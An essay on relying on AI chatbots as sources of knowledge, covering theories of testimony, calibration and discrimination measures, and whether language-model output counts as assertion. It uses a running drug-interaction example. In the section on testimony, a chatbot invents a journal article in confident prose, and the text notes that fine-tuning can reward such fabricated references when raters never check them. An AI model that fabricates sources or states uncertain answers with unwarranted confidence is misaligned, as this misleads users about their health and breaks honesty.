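# Epistemic dependence on AI sources: testimony, trust and the imitation of expressed confidence

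## Believing what others say: the basic notions

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief that one has not checked oneself and whose supporting reasons lie with someone or something else. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, history or distant places is held this way, and until recently the source was nearly always a person, a book or an institution. Since late 2022, many people have also relied on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce fluent text in reply to almost any question.

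Suppose a man on a long-term prescription hurts his back, buys a painkiller at the supermarket, and asks a chatbot whether the two drugs are safe together. The three-paragraph reply explains how the body breaks down each drug and concludes, without hedging, that they do not interact significantly at ordinary doses. He believes it and takes the tablet. He has never studied pharmacology and could not say whether the explanation describes the real mechanism or only resembles what pharmacologists write.

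Many people are in his position. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* reports early research finding that ChatGPT often recognises and explains basic drug interactions, but that its reliability varies with the clinical setting, drug class and complexity of the case. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* lists one study that put ChatGPT's accuracy on drug information queries at 50% and another that put GPT-4's accuracy on dosage at about 84%. Those models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a polished answer about medicines can come from a source with a mediocre record.

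### Hardwig's argument

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), is the standard starting point for discussions of believing what others say. Hardwig began by listing things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because of its carburetor. He could imagine what it would take to get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not how he could do so for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence is open only to people with long training.

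Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layman, B, who has none but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe p. He supposes that B has not done the inquiry, might never be able to become competent to do it, cannot judge the quality of A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig still holds that B's belief in p is rational, and he argues for this by reductio. People in a complex culture collectively know far more than any one of them could check. If it were irrational to believe what one had not checked, each person would become less rational as the culture's collective knowledge grew.

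Hardwig grants that a talented layman might free himself from any given expert by reading up on the subject and thinking for himself. But a layman who tried this on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the ones he gave up. Checking A by consulting a second expert, C, doesn't help either, since B then depends on C's judgment of A. Hardwig concludes that a rational layman may raise objections, but must let the expert decide whether they are any good.

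He allows B to refuse to defer if B has reason to think that A is lying, has a stake in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. Where the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgment or admit that his belief has a nonrational basis. B will also sometimes be fooled, because a layman's questions expose only the more obvious quacks.

Experts also rely on what others tell them. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors that reported a measurement on charmed particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. The experiment isolated 47 events. One author told Hardwig that many of them would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that if the result counts as knowledge,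 then either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows it but no individual does. He leaves the choice to the reader.

Hardwig's weakest claim is that B's good reasons are not evidence for p, only evidence that A knows what he is talking about. He observes that the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence, and that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has another kind of evidence. Both points are true of the total case for p, but B does not have the total case. For B, learning that a competent pharmacist has looked into the matter makes p more likely, and that is what most people mean by evidence. The physics example also counts against Hardwig's claim, since it would mean that each of the 99 authors lacked evidence for most of what they jointly reported. Hardwig says in a footnote that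 most of his other points hold if one grants only that B's reasons depend logically on A's.

A chatbot complicates that dependence. For Hardwig, an expert is someone whose view rests on sustained inquiry, and B needs reasons to think that such inquiry took place. The man with the painkiller may have some reasons, since the chatbot has served him well before and his friends use it. The answer's fluency is a poor reason, because wrong answers are just as fluent. It is also unclear who A is. Pharmacologists, not the chatbot, ran the drug trials, and their writings presumably shaped its output, but none of them vouched for this sentence about these two drugs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardwig's point to AI systems that draw on other AI systems, where a reader at the end of the chain would have to ask what justifies confidence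 in every link.

### Testimony, reliance, trust and defeaters

A pharmacist gives testimony when she tells a customer that two drugs do not interact and offers her word as a reason to believe it. If he believes it for that reason, the source of his belief is also called testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes how philosophers disagree about the details. C. A. J. Coady required the speaker to have relevant competence or authority, while Jennifer Lackey recognizes a kind of testimony that requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication to convey the information.

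To rely on a source, such as a thermometer, is to act or believe on the supposition that it will perform as expected. On Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows, a person who relies on something must plan around this supposition but need not be certain of it. Trust is reliance plus a further expectation, which the source can let down. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but he may feel betrayed if a friend promised to wake him and did not bother, a contrast that goes back to Annette Baier. Philosophers disagree about what exactly trust adds to reliance.

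A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* separates psychological defeaters, which are doubts a hearer has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts a hearer should have. If the man is uneasy because he remembers that the same chatbot gave him a wrong dose last month, his unease is a psychological defeater. If he feels no unease but has just read a warning about his prescription on the leaflet in the box, he has a normative defeater, and his belief is unjustified even though he doesn't doubt it.

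### Calibration and discrimination

A pharmacist who is unsure can say so, and her customer can take that into account. Stated confidence is how sure a source says it is or sounds, whether in numbers ("90%") or in words ("certainly", "I think"). People often confuse two of its properties.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the claims a well-calibrated source makes at 80%, about 80% are true. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE, for which *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, cites work by Guo and colleagues from 2017. One sorts the answers into M bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence within each band, and averages the gaps, so that a band with more answers counts for more:

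$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The notation here follows *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026): n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the fraction of answers in the band that are right, and conf(b) is the mean confidence of all answers in the band.

If a chatbot answers ten questions, states 90% confidence in each and gets six right, all ten answers fall into one band with weight 10/10, and the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If it then answers ten more at 60% confidence and again gets six right, the new band has no gap and each band has half the weight. The ECE drops to 0.15, although the answers at 90% are as misleading as before. Ten answers are also a small sample, but still informative, because a source that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right in only about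 one in eighty sets of ten, assuming its errors are independent.

Because the ECE formula uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, a source that is overconfident by 30 points scores the same as one that is underconfident by 30 points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a reliability diagram distinguishes the two. The diagram plots each band's accuracy against its confidence, and points below the diagonal mark overconfidence. The paper also warns that ECE requires every answer to be marked right or wrong. A single mark cannot show that a three-paragraph answer about a painkiller is right about the mechanism but wrong about the dose.

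Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 drug questions, gets 80 right, and labels every answer "80% sure". Its ECE is zero, but the labels don't help anyone find the 20 errors, because the correct answers have the same label. The label is still useful to a person with nothing else to go on, who should be about 80% sure of any given answer.

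The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The chatbot that always says 80% therefore scores 0.5. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with one right and one wrong answer given the same confidence, then describes the reverse case, in which discrimination is good but calibration is poor. For example, a chatbot that attaches 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its calibration is very poor because none of the answers it marks at 95% are true. A user who noticed the pattern could avoid being misled by rejecting everything below 99%, but a user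 who didn't would treat each wrong answer as nearly certain.

Bad calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor discrimination. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so someone with a record of right and wrong answers can relabel the values in the same order without lowering it. But if every answer has the same confidence value, no relabelling can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Most real sources fall between these extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a middling AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

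### Three questions about one answer

We can use these terms to separate three questions about the painkiller case: whether the man is justified in believing the answer, how sure of it he should be, and what happens to users as a group when very many of them do as he did.

Whether a person is justified in believing a chatbot's answer and whether he has the right degree of confidence in it are separate questions. If he knows that the chatbot is right about four times in five on such matters, and he has no defeater, he may well be justified in believing what it tells him. He is not justified in being certain, though an answer without a hedge encourages certainty. He might also arrive at 80% confidence by a lucky guess, which would be the right degree of confidence but held for no good reason.

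Answering the other two questions does not settle the question about the group. If a thousand users put the same question to one model, they may all get the same mistake, even if each of them was justified in believing the answer and suitably cautious, whereas a thousand customers who ask a thousand pharmacists will hear a variety of mistakes. Marchal and colleagues likewise separate effects on individuals, which come from direct interaction with an AI system, from effects on society, which come from the way such interactions compound.

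How far users share a source is partly an empirical question. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 44% of US adults reported using ChatGPT and 24% reported using Gemini, the next most common chatbot. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but only 49% use chatbots, so some people who don't use chatbots still depend on a language model. Chatbot use also varies by subject. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults use chatbots for information about that year's elections.

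## When being told something is a reason to believe it

Hardwig argued that a layman can rationally believe an expert without having the expert's evidence. That leaves open what entitles an ordinary hearer to believe that two drugs are safe together because a pharmacist says so. Few philosophers doubt that hearers can gain knowledge this way, but Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that philosophers disagree about how and when this happens. Much of the disagreement is about whether the hearer first needs evidence about the speaker.

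### Reductionism

David Hume held that a hearer needs evidence from experience to be justified in believing a report, because nothing in the report itself guarantees that it is true. Experience provides this evidence for many kinds of witness. People believe witnesses and historians, Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), because "we are accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. The hearer's justification is no stronger than his experience of such reports. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and induction. On Hume's account, the hearer has to know that speakers of the relevant kind have a good record, but doesn't have to know the individual speaker's record.

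Hardly anyone has enough evidence to confirm that people generally tell the truth without relying on things learned from others. Children accept what adults say long before they can check any of it. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, objected that if people believed only what they had examined, most of them could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, grants that nobody could vindicate testimony as a whole without relying on it, but she thinks nobody needs to. A hearer only has to settle whether this speaker is trustworthy in what she is saying now, and for that he may use everything he already knows, including what other people taught him. Her argument for this local reductionism goes roughly as follows:

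1. Flukes aside, an assertion is true if the speaker is sincere and competent. "Competent" means that if she sincerely asserted p on this occasion, p would be true.
2. People sometimes lie, and on many subjects they are often wrong.
3. If a significant share of Fs are not G, being an F is not enough to justify the conclusion that something is G.
4. A hearer can often find out whether a speaker is sincere and competent without taking that speaker's word for it.
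5. So a hearer should assess the speaker, and should believe her only if the assessment favours her.

The hearer's assessment of the speaker need not be demanding. He has to stay alert to her manner and circumstances, but he need not be able to say which cues he is responding to. He may assume that she is sincere, and that she is competent on matters people nearly always get right, such as where they work or what they had for breakfast. Fricker calls these default positions, and they hold only while he is watching for signs to the contrary. They do not extend to subjects such as drug interactions, where the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and situation. A customer presumably knows enough about a pharmacist in this respect, but not about a stranger on the bus.

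Drawing on psychological research into how well people detect deception, Michaelian (2010) concludes in *In defence of gullibility* that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. This weakens Fricker's account of sincerity, since she supposes that a liar's manner very often gives him away. It weakens her account of competence less, because she accepts that honest error is hard to detect from how someone talks, which is why she asks for prior knowledge of the speaker. Competence is also the greater concern for a man asking about painkillers, who has more to fear from an honest mistake than from a lie.

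### Default entitlement

Reid thought that hearers may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it, because human judgment is "by nature inclined to the side of belief". Long before Reid, the Nyaya school of classical Indian philosophy treated testimony as a source of knowledge that cannot be reduced to perception or inference. In the modern debate, C. A. J. Coady likened testimony to perception, which people may rely on without first proving that their eyes work. Philosophers call these views anti-reductionism.

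One argument for a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy starts from the fact that people gain a great deal of knowledge from what others tell them. If they cannot in general confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, they could gain this knowledge only by having a right to presume it, so they have that right. Fricker answers that the second step confuses confirming that testimony in general is reliable, which is hopeless, with confirming that one speaker is trustworthy about one thing, which people do all the time.

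Coady also argued from the nature of language that testimony could not exist without some connection to truth. If a community's reports bore no relation to the facts, a visitor could never work out what its words meant, or even that they were reports. Fricker agrees that a language needs some minimum of truth to survive, but she sets that minimum so low that it gives a hearer little reassurance. A language could survive, for example, even if half of all statements about medicines were false.

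Tyler Burge gave the default its best-known formulation in 1993. A person is entitled to accept what someone presents to him as true, provided that he understands it and has no stronger reasons against accepting it. As Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains, Burge assumes this principle and then argues that it has an a priori basis, which means one that does not depend on experience of how often people are right. In outline:

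1. An intelligible message that presents something as true is, on its face, the work of a rational source.
2. Reason has the function of arriving at truth, so a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truths.
3. A person may rely on this connection until he has grounds for thinking that it has broken down.
4. So he may accept an intelligible message as true unless he has stronger reasons not to.

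The entitlement requires only that the speaker present something intelligible as true, and that the hearer understand it and have no defeater that outweighs the default. The hearer does not have to know Burge's principle or be able to defend it. For the hearer to gain knowledge, what the speaker says must also be true, and many anti-reductionists add that the speaker must know it.

Fricker objects that any such blanket right would license gullibility. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) makes the related objection that Burge cannot adequately distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. The natural reply is that defeaters separate the two. An adult who hears a film star make claims about vaccines knows that actors aren't trained in immunology, and this knowledge defeats the default right to believe them.

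A default right to believe testimony leaves open whether the hearer must look for defeaters. If he must, he is already assessing the speaker, which the default was meant to spare him. If he need not, someone who never looks is as entitled to his belief as someone who looked and found nothing wrong. Fricker concludes that a genuine presumptive right must excuse the hearer from looking. An anti-reductionist can soften this by counting the doubts a hearer should have (normative defeaters) as well as those he does have, which restores some of the duty to pay attention. The camps still disagree about whether a hearer needs independent reasons to think the testimony is likely to be true, as well as no reasons against it, which *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* calls the positive reasons requirement.

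### The assurance view

Neither Fricker nor Burge pays much attention to the fact that a speaker usually addresses somebody. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, begins with a remark by J. L. Austin, who compares testifying with promising and says that a person who carelessly claims to know something may be responsible for getting her hearer into trouble. Hinchman imagines a woman who tells a man that it is noon. The man has no doubts about her watch, yet he does not treat her word as any reason to think it is noon. She may fairly feel slighted, though she would not have been slighted by a bystander who overheard her and ignored what she said.

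Hinchman's explanation is that telling someone something invites their trust, while merely asserting it within their hearing does not. A sincere teller wants the hearer to see what she is doing and, just by seeing it, to gain access to a provisional right to believe her. A hearer and an eavesdropper may have the same evidence about the speaker's reliability, but only the hearer can hold her to account if she turns out to have had no grounds. So the reason she gives him is something other than evidence. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that this reason comes from the speaker explicitly taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. She must do so freely and knowingly, so a remark that someone drugged her into making would not have the same standing.

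The speaker must therefore address the hearer, take responsibility for what she tells him and, according to Hinchman, be trustworthy on the subject. The hearer must recognise what she is doing and trust her. He needs no evidence that she is reliable, but his trust is unreasonable if there is good evidence that she is unreliable and he ought to have that evidence.

Eavesdropping poses a problem for this view. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that two drugs are safe together, and a man behind a shelf overhears. Both listeners know the same things about the pharmacist, and the drugs are no more likely to be safe because she was speaking to the customer rather than to him. If her assurance does not make the claim more likely to be true, it is hard to see how it gives the customer a better reason to believe it. If it does make the claim more likely to be true, because people take more care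 when they are accountable for what they say, then it is evidence, and the eavesdropper can use it too.

Hinchman would reply that the two men have different kinds of support. The eavesdropper has to reason from the pharmacist's reliability, while the customer can simply trust her, much as he trusts his memory of eating cereal that morning without first checking that his memory is good. Moran adds that the assurance gives the hearer a reason, while background conditions, such as whether the speaker knows what she is talking about, determine whether it is a good one. With that addition the view is defensible, but whether the hearer has a good reason now depends mostly on the speaker's reliability. The assurance view is best at explaining whom the customer may blame if the tablets make him ill.

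### Lackey and the teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) rejects an assumption shared by many writers on testimony, that a speaker can pass on only the knowledge she has. Lackey describes a creationist schoolteacher who rejects the evidence for evolution but considers it her duty to teach what that evidence supports. The teacher tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The pupils seem to gain knowledge this way, even though the teacher neither knows nor believes what she told them. Lackey concludes that whether a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony depends on the reliability of the speaker's statement, not on what the speaker believes.

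On Lackey's view, then, the speaker need not be sincere or believe what she says. Her statement must be reliable, meaning that she would not easily have made it if it were false. The hearer has more requirements to meet. He must understand the statement, believe it because of what it says, and have no undefeated defeaters. Like the reductionists, Lackey also requires him to have some positive reasons to accept what he hears, though she does not think those reasons alone could fully justify his belief.

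One can object that the teacher only passes on knowledge from biologists, who know that humans evolved and whose writing reached the classroom through the curriculum. This objection defends only the claim that a speaker can convey knowledge she lacks if someone earlier in the chain had it, which is weaker than the claim Lackey attacks. The teacher's case is consistent with that weaker claim, but it does refute the simpler idea that a hearer should always ask what the speaker herself believes.

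### A source that is usually right and always sure

Each theory has difficulty with a source that sounds equally sure of all its answers when the hearer knows that most are right and some are wrong. Suppose the source is a person, which sets aside the question of whether a chatbot can assert anything. A hospital employs an adviser to answer questions about medicines by telephone. It has checked a representative sample of 100 of his answers and published its finding that 80 were right. He gave all 100 in the same assured voice. A caller who has read this asks him about two drugs, and he tells her they are safe together.

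Burge's default would let her accept the answer without evidence about the adviser, so long as nothing defeats it. There is a good argument that what she has read does defeat it:

1. The default entitlement lasts only while the hearer has no undefeated reason to doubt the speaker on the matter in hand.
2. The caller knows that about one in five of the adviser's answers is wrong.
3. He sounds as sure when he is wrong as when he is right, and she has no other way to tell the wrong answers from the right ones.
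4. So, as far as she can tell, the answer she has just heard has about a one-in-five chance of being wrong.
5. A one-in-five chance of error is a reason to doubt the answer, and only further evidence could remove it.
6. So the caller has lost the default entitlement, and any justification she has for believing the answer must come from evidence.

She can still believe the adviser, because his record is evidence that supports being about 80% sure of each answer. But the conclusion does mean that she can no longer take an answer as true simply because he presented it as true. This matters most when she combines several answers. If her plan for the week is safe only if three of them are right, it has about an even chance of being safe (0.8³ ≈ 0.51, assuming that his errors are independent), whereas a caller who had accepted each answer as true would see no risk.

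The third premise is true because the adviser sounds equally confident in every answer. If he had hesitated over the 20 answers he got wrong and no others, she could have kept the default for those he gave firmly. Because his confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, she has to apply his overall error rate to each answer. Better calibration alone would not change that. An adviser who said "I'm about 80% sure" every time would not be inviting her to believe him outright, but she still couldn't tell from his confidence which answers were more likely to be wrong.

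An anti-reductionist's best chance of resisting the argument is to reject the fifth premise. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from information that merely cancels the right to presume that she is trustworthy. A record of 80% is at most the second kind, since it makes the adviser's answer more likely true than false. If only strong evidence of untrustworthiness can defeat the right to presume trustworthiness, the caller keeps that right. But she may then accept outright an answer that, on everything she knows, has a 20% chance of being wrong. Her right to do so no longer reflects what she knows, so an anti-reductionist does better to give it up in this case.

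Another objection is that the argument proves too much. People in general are overconfident, so if known overconfidence defeats the default, it seems to defeat it for almost everybody. But the default survives on everyday matters, where the second premise is false. People who say where they live, for example, are nearly always right, however sure they sound. The default does lapse on subjects such as investments or the causes of back pain, where people are often both sure and wrong. People already treat it that way, since few would act on a stranger's stock tip merely because he sounded certain. The default therefore covers less testimony than Reid or Burge supposed, and the argument gives no reason to treat the adviser more harshly than anyone else with his record.

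A better objection is that reliability varies by subject. Suppose that 70 of the 100 questions concerned common drugs and 30 concerned rare ones, and that the adviser got 68 of the 70 right (97%) and 12 of the 30 (40%). If the caller is asking about common drugs, 80% is too low a figure, and she can reasonably be nearly sure that he is right. Hinchman makes the same point about memory: being bad at remembering names does not count against one's memory of breakfast. But the objection helps only a caller who knows the adviser's record on each kind of question and which kind hers is. Her confidence then rests on evidence about his reliability, as Fricker said it should. A caller who knows only that his reliability varies has no better figure than 80%.

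The last reply is that a general warning need not defeat belief in a particular answer. People know that reference books contain mistakes and still believe the entry on the boiling point of ethanol. An author can reasonably believe each sentence of her book and still admit in the preface that some of them are surely false. This reply is correct where errors are rare. If there is one mistake in a thousand entries, the doubt about any one entry is too small to matter. A notice that a source "can make mistakes" gives no error rate and is true of every source, so it should hardly change what anyone believes. The caller, however, knows the error rate, and it is high. The default lapses somewhere between one error in a thousand and one in five, but no theory of testimony specifies exactly where. The threshold presumably varies with the stakes, since, as Fricker notes, people are less ready to accept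 a claim without checking when much depends on its being true.

This case also raises a problem for reductionism. Fricker's own precept is that one should not conclude that something is G from its being F when a significant share of Fs are not G. One-fifth of the adviser's answers are wrong, which is surely a significant share, so by this precept the caller should not conclude that the answer is true because the adviser gave it. Yet the adviser's record is exactly the sort of evidence that Fricker asks for. The problem can be solved by allowing for degrees of confidence. The caller may be 80% sure that the answer is true, and whether that counts as believing it is a further question. Fricker says that a fuller version of her account would include degrees of confirmation, and this case shows that it needs them.

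This case is harder for Hinchman, because on his account trust is reasonable only if the speaker is trustworthy on the subject, and he gives no rule for a speaker who is trustworthy four times in five. The adviser also takes the same responsibility for all 100 answers, so although callers he misled can blame him, his assurance doesn't help anyone tell which answers will mislead.

### Which answers to count

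So far we have assumed that the adviser has a reliability, which raises the reference-class problem. A reliability of 80% describes a class of answers, since a single answer is just right or wrong, and every answer belongs to many classes. The answer the caller got belongs with everything the adviser has said, but also with his answers about medicines, his answers about common drugs, and his answers given late on a Friday. He may be right at a different rate in each class, and nothing in the answer itself shows which class to use.

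If the caller uses the widest class, she ignores information she has, as when she applies the overall 80% to a question about a rare drug. The narrowest class contains only the answer she has just heard. Its rate is either 100% or zero, and she could know which only if she already knew whether the drugs are safe together. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. This advice is sensible, but as the class narrows, there is soon too little data. Of the 30 questions about rare drugs, perhaps four were about the caller's own, and three right answers out of four are very little evidence about whether the fifth is right.

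Classes of questions also overlap. Suppose the adviser is right on 40% of questions about rare drugs and on 90% of questions about interactions, and the caller asks about an interaction that involves a rare drug. Her question belongs to both classes, and neither class contains the other. The two figures do not determine how often he is right on questions of both kinds, which could be more than 90% or less than 40% of the time if such questions are few. She needs a record of his answers to those questions, or some understanding of why he makes mistakes. If he uses an old handbook that leaves out newer drugs, for instance, she should ask when the drug in her question came on the market.

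Hinchman notices the problem in a footnote, where he asks whether the subject of a man's memory is what he had for breakfast or what he did in the last 24 hours. Hinchman doubts that one could settle this outside the full context of justification, and does not see why it should matter if one cannot. He is right about breakfast, because a healthy memory scores well in either class, but the adviser's score is 97% or 40% depending on which class is chosen.

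A reasonable rule is that a hearer should base her confidence in an answer on the features of her question that she can recognise and has reason to think affect how often the source is right. Two people may therefore be justified in having different degrees of confidence in the same answer. A pharmacist who knows that the adviser is unreliable on rare drugs should doubt an answer about one, even if an ordinary caller could justifiably be 80% sure of it.

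This answer is less useful to Lackey, whose theory requires the statement itself to be reliable, whatever the hearer knows about it. Her requirement belongs with reliabilism, the theory that beliefs are justified when they come from processes that usually yield truths. Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* calls reliabilism the dominant theory in contemporary analytic epistemology. Reliabilists face the same difficulty about perception and memory, because any process that produces a belief is an instance of many types. The problem is easy to miss in the schoolteacher's case, because she would have taught the same lesson under almost any description of what she was doing. In the adviser's case, Lackey would have to say whether his statement belongs with his answers about common drugs, his answers about interactions or all his answers. Until she does, her theory does not settle whether the caller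 can learn from him that her drugs are safe together.

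## Whether a language model's answer counts as testimony

The hospital adviser's answers were clearly testimony because he was a person, but it is an open question whether a chatbot's answers are. Suppose the man with the painkiller asks his chatbot for a source before he takes the tablet. The chatbot repeats that the two drugs are safe together and cites a 2014 article, with two authors, a journal and page numbers. The drugs are safe together and the journal exists, but the article does not. The model generated the true statement and the invented reference in the same confident prose, and the man cannot tell which is true without looking up the article.

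Philosophers have variously classified output like this as assertion, an instrument reading, secondhand human testimony or fiction, and some have coined new categories for it. The classification could matter because most theories of testimony involve a speaker who presents a claim as true or vouches for it. If nobody does that here, the man needs other grounds for his belief.

### Assertion and sanctions

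When people testify, they ordinarily assert something, which means they put it forward as true. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) use the name "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" for the view that current chatbots also make assertions. They argue that the thesis deserves serious attention, though they also find the recent objections to it weighty. The thesis is appealing because someone who asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer in plain English would be puzzled to hear that the chatbot had claimed nothing. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that chatbots have minds and perform full-blown speech acts. Peter Graham examined their case at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026).

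In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say that something can make assertions only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. An output has a descriptive function, roughly, if its purpose is to represent how things are, as with the needle of a fuel gauge.

A language model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of human text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) explains that prompting such a model amounts to asking which words are likely to come next. If the text so far is about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, "the Shire" is an appropriate continuation, even though no such place exists. By the same standard, the invented article succeeds if it looks like the sort of reference that would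 appear at that point in the text.

Developers then usually train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a model fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping to what its sources support), may meet the first requirement, because describing things accurately is now part of what its outputs are for. But this depends largely on what the fine-tuning rewarded. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) distinguishes rewards based on a rater's approval from rewards based on a check against an independent criterion. A rater who likes to see references but never looks them up will reward the invented article along with the real ones. So the same model might have a descriptive function when it produces claims about drugs but not when it produces citations.

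According to Butlin and Viebahn, even a fine-tuned model fails the second requirement, which they derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. An earlier version of their paper, as reported by Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, gives three conditions for sanctioning a speaker. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A chatbot could meet the first two, but losing credibility is not bad for it. If the man discovers that the article doesn't exist, he may complain or switch to another chatbot, and the company may lose money, but the model is no worse off. In a keynote lecture on dialogue, Schlangen (2025) states the underlying idea that nothing counts as a commitment unless breaking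 it can have consequences.

Butlin and Viebahn's account requires a speaker to be the kind of thing others can sanction, which allows for assertions by people with nothing to lose. A dying man who tells the nurse where he hid his will can still make an assertion, even though there is no time left to sanction him. Training is a harder case for the account. Developers penalise wrong answers and the model changes as a result, which looks a little like punishment. Yet a technician who recalibrates a set of scales does not punish them, because scales have no interests to set back. Training would likewise count as a sanction only if it set back some interest of the model's, and whether models have interests is a separate, unsettled question. Anyone who thinks they do should conclude that fine-tuned models may be able to assert after all.

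A person or organization can also assert something through a model, which Butlin and Viebahn call a proxy assertion. If a hospital puts a chatbot on its website and promises to stand by its answers, the hospital has arguably told its patients whatever the chatbot tells them, and they know to hold the hospital responsible. Sparrow et al. (2025) conclude in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is too strong as a claim about justification in general, because the rings in a tree stump justify a belief about the tree's age even though nobody accepts responsibility for them. But it is right about being given someone's word, and it counts against treating the answers of the man's chatbot as testimony unless its makers stand behind each sentence it produces.

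### Respect and quasi-testimony

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same verdict from the ethics of conversation. He reserves the word "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a speaker gives her word as part of a shared inquiry. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect for her hearer, meaning that she is disposed to take his aim in the conversation properly into account and to act accordingly.
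2. In a joint undertaking that depends on cooperation, whoever receives such respect ought to return it. Otherwise he is free-riding on the other person's efforts.
3. Nobody owes this respect to a present-day language model.
4. So present-day models do not have it, and they cannot be cooperative speakers.
5. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way the best cases of assertion do, and that requires the ability to cooperate.
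6. So present-day models cannot make assertions.

The evidence for the third step is that people owe a friend an explanation or an apology if they walk off while the friend is talking, but owe a chatbot nothing if they close the browser tab while it is still generating its answer.

A defender of chatbot assertion might say instead that models make "quasi-assertions", which need no beliefs or intentions but inform people just as assertions do. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it, for the reason already given, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge from the human one. He gives much the same answer to the objection that a sufficiently accurate model can pass on knowledge without respecting anyone. He agrees that it can, but compares this to the way macaques inform one another by reliable signals. He says that young children,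 who also pass on knowledge without being fully cooperative speakers, do it in a different way too.

His argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. The example of the closed tab shows that a user cannot wrong a model by ignoring it. Almotahari suggests this is because a model is not vulnerable to the kind of harm a snub can do. But he defines discursive respect as a disposition to serve the hearer's aim, and something that cannot be hurt could still have that disposition very dependably. Almotahari would answer that no disposition plays the role of respect unless it creates a claim to respect in return. That may be so, but then his conclusion depends mostly on how he defines respect. Butlin and Viebahn's point that nobody can hold the model to its word supports the conclusion better.

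Almotahari shows what is odd about the invented article. If a pharmacist made up a reference, her customer would learn that she did not care whether she got things right for him. Almotahari holds that this would undermine the justification her assertion might otherwise have given him. On his view, the man with the chatbot never had that kind of justification, so he cannot lose it. The man may still have independent evidence that the chatbot's output is usually right.

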